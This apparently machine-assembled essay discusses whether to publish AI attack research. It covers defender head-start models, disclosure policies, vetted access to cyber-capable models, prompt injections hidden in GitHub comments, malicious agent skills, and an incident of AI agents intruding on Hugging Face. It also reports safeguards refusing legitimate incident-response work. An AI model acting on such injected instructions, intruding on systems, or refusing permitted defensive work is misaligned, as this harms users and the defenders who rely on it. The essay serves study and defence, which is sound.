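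Attackers' prior knowledge is a good reason to publish only if defenders lack the same knowledge. If attackers would have carried out 150 of the 200 acts with their own tools, the extra harm falls to 50, which favors release. But defenders may also have had other sources. If they would have prevented 100 of the 120 acts anyway, *D* falls to 20 and the total benefit falls to 50, which only equals the extra harm.

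Full release may pass the test and still be worse than a more limited release, so the researcher should compare her options and choose the one with the largest value of *D* + *S* − *A*. She has to estimate all three terms, partly from how criminals have used earlier tools. The sum treats everybody's losses as interchangeable, but the Menlo Report's principle of justice also requires her to ask whether the people who bear the harm are the ones who benefit.

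### Giving defenders a head start

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study the limited release of a new AI model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The developer can release the model to everyone at once, keep it from everyone, or give it to defenders some weeks before attackers. Defenders and attackers then race over one or more vulnerabilities in one-week rounds.

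The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. Once the patch is out, the attacker can compare it with the old software to locate the flaw. Every step except shipping has some chance of succeeding each week. If that chance is 25%, the step takes four weeks on average, because the expected wait is one divided by the weekly chance.

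The calculation below adds up these waits for a single flaw. The old model is Claude Opus 4.6 and the new one is Claude Mythos Preview, with the chances that Landolt and colleagues assign to each. The calculation allows one week for shipping and ignores the possibility that the attacker studies the patch.

| Who has the new model | Defender ships a patch after | Attacker has an exploit after |
|---|---|---|
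| Nobody | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both sides | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defender only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up both but doubles the attacker's lead, from about a week and a half to three weeks. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender slightly ahead. Landolt and colleagues conclude that people's protection depends on the gap between the two sides' abilities, not on how able they both are.

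A long head start also loses the developer money and leaves everyone else without the model. The developer therefore maximises the defender's welfare minus a fixed penalty for each week of delay. For the change from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two vulnerabilities, the best head start was 24 weeks. This reduced attack frequency from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. With one vulnerability, the best head start was 12 weeks.

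These durations rest on weak inputs. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the weekly chances from test results. They could not find the cost of delay in public data, so they chose a value, and the length of the head start depends on it. When they varied the weekly chances at random, some head start was still best in 80% to 95% of cases. They present the model as support for the strategy, not for a precise number of days.

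The model also simplifies the contest. The defender can see everything the attacker does, which makes the defender look more effective, while the attacker tries only to cause damage, regardless of cost, which overstates the harm. Attackers never obtain the new AI model early, and no rival developer releases a similar one during the head start, although in practice such a release could suddenly end the advantage.

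The same reasoning supports sending an attack tool to defenders first, but only if they can fix the weakness in time. If a weakness is so hard to fix that each week of work has a 1% chance of producing a patch, developing the patch alone takes 100 weeks on average. If a jailbreak has no complete fix, no realistic head start is long enough.

### Delay and redaction

Researchers who delay publication usually agree on a deadline. In the economic models of disclosure that Landolt and colleagues review, the best deadline is long enough for the vendor to write a patch and short enough to stop the vendor from putting it off. The customary 90 days is a compromise of this kind.

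AI is making it harder to keep flaws secret for that long. In September 2026 the security newsletter tl;dr sec summarised an argument that embargoes no longer provide time for a fix, because an AI agent can find a flaw from a rumour alone. In May, participants in an open-source security mailing list had disagreed about whether to report flaws publicly. One participant, ROI AI (2026), called public reports careless in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* and said that engineers who described vulnerabilities in detail were creating "roadmaps" for attacks. Both points favour shorter delays and more discreet reports, but small maintainers may be unable to fix flaws any faster.

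Governments have begun to help with the volume. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the White House set up a voluntary clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, where federal agencies, AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate repairs to software flaws that AI has found. The clearinghouse suits patchable flaws, so it would help more with the image-loading bug than with the jailbreak.

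Redaction means publishing the study without its most dangerous details. Evaluators should explain why they built a test, which risks it examines and the contexts in which its results apply, according to ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on a Canadian government website. The researcher can do all this without printing the malicious email. Her readers then have to take her word that the email worked, unless someone she trusts can repeat the test.

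USENIX tries to preserve that check. For its 2026 security conference, authors had to submit the code and data needed to evaluate their paper along with it, and reviewers could use them. Acceptance depended on keeping this material publicly available. Authors could withhold material if they explained a good reason in an appendix, such as keeping attackers from using a method "before defenses are deployed".

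That exception fits the image bug well, because the authors can release the code after the repair. It fits the jailbreak less well, because a complete defence may never arrive. In that case the authors could withhold the tool indefinitely or argue that a partial defence is enough, and reviewers would have to decide case by case.

### Transluce's policy and AEF-1

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, handles unfixable flaws more explicitly. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco that evaluates AI systems. It treats a flaw as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, it could give malicious users real help in causing concrete, near-term harm, and a specific, feasible fix exists. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making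 an honest effort to fix the flaw. If the flaw may affect other companies' systems, Transluce may warn them too.

Most of what Transluce finds falls into another category, behavioural flaws, such as flattering users or handling a mental health crisis badly. It decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice of these flaws. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help the public. Revealing that a chatbot flatters people gives attackers little help and lets customers choose another product.

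Universal jailbreaks don't fit clearly into either category. Transluce lists them as security vulnerabilities, but many lack the specific fix that its definition requires. Another clause helps by allowing Transluce to withhold details that would mainly benefit malicious users, especially when nobody can patch the system, as with a downloadable model. Transluce may also withhold some attack text to check later whether a developer has fixed the general problem or just blocked the published examples.

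Transluce may give no advance notice to developers that offer researchers no safe harbour or have repeatedly retaliated against them. This gives developers a reason to protect researchers, but it could harm their customers, who would learn of a flaw at the same time as attackers.

The policy is meant to comply with AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations drawn up by the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also calls for openness about methods, findings and the terms of access. An evaluator that withholds an attack can still be open by saying what it has left out and why.

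The public then has to trust the evaluator's reasons. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 gives too little basis for that trust. Its checklist asks whether evaluators currently work for the company or a direct competitor, which misses people who have just left or are waiting for a job offer. He cites a METR assessment of Anthropic that recorded "No" although one evaluator was discussing a job at Anthropic. Someone who hopes to join a company has a motive to call its embarrassing flaws too dangerous to publish.

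### Vetted access to Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known recent case of restricted access involved a whole model. In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. The programme began with nearly 50 partners, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Mozilla used its early access to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6, according to Landolt and colleagues.

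In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, including power, water and telecommunications companies and healthcare providers. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration access, but many small open-source projects would struggle to qualify, even though large companies build on their code.

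South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reported that the general public got a version of the technology with safeguards the same month. Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has filters that send risky requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Selected users get Claude Mythos 5, with some of those filters removed. Anthropic expected the filters to act in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests.

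The exclusive period thus lasted about two months, well short of the 168 days in *The Oracle's Gambit*. But the filters can preserve some of the defenders' advantage after public release, because an attacker who asks Fable 5 for an exploit should get only Opus 4.8's help. A single researcher who published a jailbreak that defeated the filters would give that advantage to anyone with a subscription, and could undo the developer's staged release.

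The filters also hinder defenders outside the programme. Anthropic later described its efforts to reach more of them in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

Vetting is harder for an individual researcher. Anthropic runs its model on its own servers and can cut off a user who abuses it. Once the email researcher has sent her program to a colleague, she can't take it back, and one careless recipient can make it public. She could more safely keep the program on her own machine and run it against any defence that another group sends her. This lets others test their work without holding the tool, though it takes up her time and makes them depend on her goodwill.

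### Publishing only the defence or the test set

The researcher could instead release her mock company with a fixed set of malicious emails, each written to make an assistant send an invented secret to an address that can't receive mail. Developers could test their assistants on it, and an attacker would get examples but no means of adapting them to a real target. The drawback is that fixed tests become outdated, as AgentDojo's standard attacks did.

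Attackers can learn even from a released defence. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a 2019 model that its creators built to write fake news articles so they could study how to detect them. When the creators used their detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. Anyone with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way before publishing them, which is a reason to keep the detector private.

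A larger scheme would combine private reports with public defences. In August 2026 members of an industry alliance convened by NVIDIA proposed an exchange called SAFE, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE could publish reusable tests, detection rules and recommended settings. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects the near-miss reports to be the most valuable, because organisations would otherwise not report an agent that probes a boundary and fails. The proposal is still a draft, and companies would have to trust the exchange with information about their failures.

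### The dispute over prompt-injection text

Security practitioners disagree most sharply about whether to publish the text of prompt injections. In November 2025 Disesdi Susanna Cox argued that testers who post collections of working prompts endanger their own clients. She wrote that no patch exists and that blocking even 50,000 prompts leaves a nearly infinite number of variations. An attacker can take one published prompt and keep modifying it until it works.

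Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, quoted her at length and disagreed. (OPSEC, or operational security, means keeping useful information from an adversary.) He considers a defence that stops 50% to 90% of attacks well worth having, and thinks defenders need to see real attacks to build one. In his view, capable attackers have long known how to generate and combine prompts automatically. He says the testers he knows never publish prompts that worked against a customer. He compares the dispute to an older one over Metasploit, a public toolkit of ready-made attacks. He says research by his own AI system suggested that such sharing helps defenders more, but he admits the results were mixed, so this is weak support.

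*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, a post from April 2025, starts from Cox's premise but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that because prompt injection can't be fixed, private reporting creates an illusion of safety. A vendor blocks one prompt and declares the problem solved, and users never learn how much risk they have accepted. The post recommends sharing injections quickly and openly, as security companies do with malicious software, and saving private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's design that the vendor can correct.

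The comparison with malicious software is less helpful than it looks. As the post notes, companies often share a hash, a short fingerprint that lets others identify and block a file but doesn't contain the file, so they cannot run it. A prompt has no equally useful fingerprint, because changing one word changes the fingerprint, so companies usually have to share the prompt itself, which contains the attack.

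The disagreement depends partly on what defenders can do with an example. If all they can do is block it, Cox is right that they gain very little. But a company that sees an email assistant forward a confidential message may decide to stop the assistant from emailing outside addresses, which protects against prompts nobody has written yet. One or two examples are enough to justify that decision. A collection of thousands adds much less for such a company, although it can help developers train and test their models.

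Cox's and Miessler's arguments also both support drawing the line between a single attack email and the program that adapts it to each new defence. If attackers can easily produce variations, a single published email gives them little, and keeping it secret protects few people. The program would help them more, unless they already have one as good. The email researcher could therefore publish a few examples that no longer work against the assistant she tested, explain the weakness in general terms, and withhold the program until she has better evidence about who would use it.

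## Who has benefited from published attack tools

Whether releasing an attack tool does more harm than good depends on what attackers and defenders do with it. Hardly anyone has tracked this for attacks on AI systems. The records for ordinary software are better. They cover more than twenty years and show that both attackers and defenders react to publication.

### Exploit code for ordinary software

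Publication puts pressure on vendors to release patches. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) studied how quickly vendors fixed flaws reported to CERT, a US centre that coordinates disclosure, and to the website SecurityFocus. Once an unpatched flaw became public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment, though users still had to install it.

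Attackers also react to disclosure. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used decoy computers to count attacks on particular flaws. When a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined. The jump probably happened because attackers had studied the patch. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) used alerts from companies' intrusion detection systems to compare full disclosure with more limited disclosure. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner and reached more companies, although the total number of attacks did not change.

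These studies concern news of a flaw, with or without working code. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which helps companies decide what to patch first, is more relevant to the dispute over tools. Its first version, described by Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2021), estimated the chance that attackers would exploit a flaw within a year. In that model, published demonstration code multiplied the odds by about 4.5, and code packaged in a toolkit such as Metasploit multiplied them by about 7.4. A flaw with a 1% chance of exploitation would therefore have roughly a 4% chance if someone had published demonstration code for it.

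In the same model, however, the odds were more than 11 times as high if Microsoft made the product. Attackers like widely used software, and so do the researchers who write exploit code. This confounds any simple comparison, as an example with invented figures shows. Here publication has no effect at all on attacks:

| Invented flaws | Attacked, code published | Attacked, no code published |
|---|---|---|
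| 100 in popular software | 24 of 80 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| 1,000 in obscure software | 1 of 100 (1%) | 9 of 900 (1%) |
| All flaws | 25 of 180 (13.9%) | 15 of 920 (1.6%) |

The bottom row shows that attacks are more than eight times as likely when code has been published, but publication may not cause all of that difference. EPSS gives better figures because it accounts for the vendor and several other features, but it cannot adjust for unrecorded features that attract attackers. It was also built to predict attacks, and a feature can help predict attacks without causing them.

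The software record therefore suggests that publishing attack tools speeds up both repair and attack. This evidence is less reassuring for AI, because the benefit comes mostly from patches and many AI weaknesses have no patch.

### Hidden instructions on GitHub

The closest thing to a record of attacks on AI agents comes from GitHub. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments from August 2025 to September 2026. They looked for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes on to an agent. AI classifiers narrowed 4.9 million items with hidden text to 13,141. The researchers then removed text that came from projects' own templates and reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand.

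Most of the hidden text addressed to AI was harmless, such as text that projects used to coordinate their own agents. Only 43 items were attacks, about one in 3.3 million. Of these, 19 tried to steal passwords or other secrets, 16 tried to make the agent do the attacker a favour, and 8 tried to fake the agent's verdict on a report or proposal.

The attackers often chose their targets with care. In 24 cases they addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and in nine they named its tools or output fields, which they could have learned only from the project's workflow files. This suggests that they weren't novices pasting in prompts from a published collection, although a novice could have had an AI model read the files.

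Some of the attackers may have been researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that security testers often use to prove that an attack works, and several targeted projects that pay bounties. Nakibly and Babo excluded 11 tests that were harmless and declared as tests, but counted these six because the services can receive real secrets. Readers therefore can't tell from the published record which attackers were criminals and which were testing strangers' projects without permission.

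The study also cannot show whether anyone reused published research, because it did not compare the attacks with prompts in papers or toolkits. Researchers have written a great deal about hiding instructions in invisible characters, but among the introductory files of two million popular projects, only one contained such an instruction to an agent. This is weak evidence that attackers ignore the literature, because all 43 attacks appeared in bug reports and proposed changes, where the study searched only for text hidden in HTML comments. It would have missed instructions hidden there in invisible characters.

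The search also left out the files that hold an agent's standing instructions. GitInject's most effective attack used such a file, so the count would miss anyone who copied it. GitInject came out in June 2026. Excluding 11 identical traps that one account set in its own projects, the study found four attacks in June, five in July, eight in August and four in September. These numbers are too small to show whether GitInject's publication had an effect.

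To see whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 against five current models with mock tools. Four models never followed the attacks' instructions, but the fifth, a small, fast model like those a project might use to sort every new report, followed them in eight attacks, at least in part. When the researchers removed the HTML comments, it followed none.

The researchers have published every finding along with their detection program. This probably adds little danger, since 34 of the attacks were still on GitHub in November, where anyone could read them. Maintainers can use the published attacks to test their own agents.

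### Malicious agent skills

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with small programs, that lets an agent do a new task. It usually runs with all the privileges of the person who installs it. In January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two public registries to find out how many were malicious (*Do Not Mention This to the User*, 2026).

Pattern matching, assisted by a language model, picked out 4,287 suspicious skills. The researchers ran each for up to 60 seconds in a sandbox baited with fake passwords and keys. Two researchers then independently examined the 762 skills that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, or one in every 627 collected. The true number is probably higher, because 93.2% of the 413 suspicious but unconfirmed skills they rechecked contained triggers that had stayed dormant during the test.

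A single publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills by filling in one template with a different brand name each time. Every copy contained the same 26 lines of assurances that users' passwords were safe. This illustrates what critics of release fear, because a reusable tool let one attacker do the work of dozens. But the publisher seems to have written the template itself, and Liu and colleagues did not try to trace any skill to published research.

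Some attackers copied harmless work. One malicious skill for making presentations was 98.3% identical to a legitimate one, with three added lines that sent the user's files to an outside server. Withholding attack research would not have prevented this.

The study gives clearer evidence that defenders reused published accounts of attacks. The researchers chose their detection patterns partly from such accounts, including Cato Networks' demonstration of a skill that delivered ransomware. The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. The published descriptions therefore helped to get the skills removed, although it isn't clear that anyone needed working attack code for this.

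Liu and colleagues controlled their samples more tightly than the GitHub researchers did. They published their labels and detection program, but anyone who wants the complete malicious skills must give an institutional affiliation and a purpose, and agree not to pass the skills on. The restriction seems right, since a skill is ready to run and these had already been taken down.

### Attack and repair by the same models

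Another way to approach the question is to give the same AI system both jobs. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, asked agents to exploit software flaws and, separately, to repair them. One part of the study used 209 publicly known memory flaws:

| Model | Successful attacks (of 209) | Successful repairs (of 209) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
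| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

The two stronger attackers did better at attack than at repair. GPT-5.3-Codex did better at repair, but the difference could be due to chance. The results also depended on the type of flaw. Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 cases in which a program uses memory it has already released, but repaired only 11. In two sets of cryptographic tasks, repair scores were higher than attack scores.

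A model might have seen the solutions to public flaws during training, so the researchers also built five test environments around flaws with no published solution. Some were real flaws that they had reported privately and nobody had yet patched. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three.

After a defending agent had blocked the original exploit, at least one other exploit worked in 92 of 524 tests. In another experiment, attacking and defending agents took turns and could see each other's work. The defender changed the code in 117 rounds and won only two of them. This result overstates the defender's weakness, because the attacker also won whenever a repair broke the program, and many rounds came from the same continuing contest.

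These results support the head start proposed in *The Oracle's Gambit*, at least for kinds of software that a tool can break more easily than it can fix. Landolt, one of that paper's authors, also worked on this study. But writing a patch is only part of defence, and the study included no real attackers, so it is evidence of what such tools can do but not of who has used them.

Heldt and colleagues withheld the private software, the exploits and the agents' records, partly because of the danger of misuse. They were also concerned that published solutions could end up in future models' training data and make their test scores unreliable, which is a risk even when the tests are harmless. Other researchers can ask for controlled access.

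### Criminal and defensive use of open tools

*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, contains the most direct record of criminals learning from researchers. In the case, from June 2026, someone had built a malware laboratory run by several AI agents, whose job was to search security research for new attack techniques, test them against commercial security products and report the results. This supports the worry that AI lowers the skill needed to turn a paper into an attack, but the techniques were for hiding malware, not for attacking AI systems.

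Another of GAO's cases, however, did not require anyone's research. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to break into devices protected by weak passwords that had already been stolen.

Ordinary open-source attack tools are also used in AI-assisted crime. In November 2025, Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The group relied mostly on open-source tools for penetration testing (authorised break-ins to find weaknesses) and little on malware of its own. Those tools had been public for years, so the case is better evidence of what a model can do with existing tools than of the effect of releasing a new one.

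There is less evidence about open tools built on language models. HexStrike AI, released in 2025, lets a model operate more than 150 security programs. Soon afterwards, the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were discussing how to use it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix equipment, and that some claimed success. These posts show interest in the tool, but they are poor evidence that anyone completed an attack.

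Defensive use is easier to document because defenders have no reason to hide it. In February 2024, Microsoft released PyRIT, a toolkit that automates attacks on AI systems. The company said its testers had used PyRIT to generate several thousand malicious prompts for a Copilot product and assess the answers within hours instead of weeks. NVIDIA used garak, an open-source program that tries many known attacks on a model, to test its Nemotron-4 340B model.

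Both examples come from companies that develop the tools and want others to adopt them. They show that defenders used the tools, but not how many attacks this prevented. Neither company needed to release its tools to test its own products, so the benefit of release goes to other users, whose results are mostly unpublished.

The record of criminal use is incomplete for a different reason. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A company can find misuse of its own service, but it can't see what people do with a downloaded model. The case studies also don't show what share of all misuse they represent.

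### Hugging Face's refused requests

Restrictions can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found while responding to the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. To reconstruct what the intruder had done, its staff had to give AI models large amounts of real attack code and commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure — July 2026* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

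Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The model helped staff work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Running it locally also kept the stolen passwords in those records inside the company's systems.

Clem Delangue, the chief executive, concluded from this that it is dangerous to depend on closed models during an attack. He told Fortune (2026) that open ones "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". His company makes its money from sharing open models. In its more cautious written account, the company advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but said the experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

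Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, argues that restrictions meant to make people safer may be making them less safe. He found it infuriating that Hugging Face could not get help from OpenAI's models against OpenAI's models. He was partly guessing, because, as SC Media noted, Hugging Face did not say which models had refused. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs described a similar problem with another company's models, telling SC Media that he still used the older Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models blocked more of his legitimate analysis.

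The case is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct a defender at a bad moment, but weaker evidence that open models make attackers and defenders more equal. Hugging Face at first suspected that the intruder was using a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. The agents actually ran on OpenAI's own models, and their advantage did not come from a published tool or downloadable model.

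The GitHub study found a milder form of the same problem. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer for 22 of the 43 malicious items it was asked to handle. This stopped the attacks but also left the legitimate tasks undone. In six cases, the model still gave no answer after the researchers removed the hidden text.

### Vetted access since July

The usual remedy for this problem is to relax the safeguards for vetted defenders. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot of such a scheme in February. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) described an expansion in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but OpenAI added Hugging Face only after the intrusion.

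Access has since grown quickly. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval by September. In the same publication, the company promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and other support. Water utilities, local governments and open-source maintainers were among the groups to receive priority. In November OpenAI announced a specialised model for finding and patching flaws, with stricter guardrails against misuse, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026).

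Anthropic reorganised its own scheme in October, merging Project Glasswing into it and creating three levels of access. The lowest covers defensive work. A later version of Anthropic's rules explicitly includes incident response and malware analysis at this level, the work that Hugging Face had needed to do. The middle level adds attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. The highest is for organisations that test systems such as power grids.

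Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of these levels. Claude Opus 5.5 tried ten simulated attack exercises five times each. Without special access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. At the defensive level they stopped 46 at some point during the attempt, and at the middle level they stopped none. In this test, the levels worked as intended against attacks. To test for the Hugging Face problem, researchers would give the model a victim's records of an attack and count how often the safeguards blocked the analysis.

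Another difficulty is that a company that applies once it is under attack will probably get its answer too late. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives a target of seven business days for a decision, while the agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days. OpenAI partly solves this by letting approved security firms use its models on a client's behalf, including for incident response, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). The client needs no approval of its own because it never gets direct access to the model, but it does have to hire one of the firms.

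Anthropic's scheme also normally requires the company to retain users' data to look for misuse. A victim may not want to send stolen passwords to a provider that will store them. Some customers are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

Independent researchers remain at a disadvantage because they can apply to Anthropic only for the defensive level. If the researcher with the email assistant works alone, she could study malicious software but could not get the access meant for simulated attacks. An open attack tool may therefore be more useful to her than to a large company with approval.

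Restricted access has substantially benefited the organisations that have it. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July, according to Help Net Security. That figure doesn't measure how many flaws were fixed or attacks prevented, and it can't be used to estimate how many more flaws a public release would have uncovered, or how many of them attackers would have found first.

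### How to trace the effect of a release

The 43 attacks on GitHub are public, and so are many collections of prompt injections. Researchers could compare the two sets and their dates to see whether any attacker had copied published text or changed it only slightly. The comparison would miss attackers who borrowed an idea and wrote their own version. It also could not show whether an attacker who copied a prompt would otherwise have written another or given up.

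To measure that, researchers would need similar attacks whose publication did not depend on how attractive they were. Several teams with attack tools they would be equally willing to release now or in six months could draw lots to decide which to release first. Researchers could then compare the two groups over those six months, counting real attacks of each kind and the repairs that vendors and users made. Because the draw would set the timing at random, popular targets should be spread evenly between the groups.

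Such a trial would be ethical only for tools that the teams could already justify releasing immediately, which excludes the most dangerous ones. It would also need many tools, because recorded attacks on AI agents are rare. Each tool could carry a harmless mark, such as an odd phrase in its prompts, to help researchers recognise copies, though a careful attacker would remove it. Somebody would also have to look beyond GitHub, because a malicious message to an email assistant arrives in a private mailbox, where only the user, the employer or the vendor can find it.
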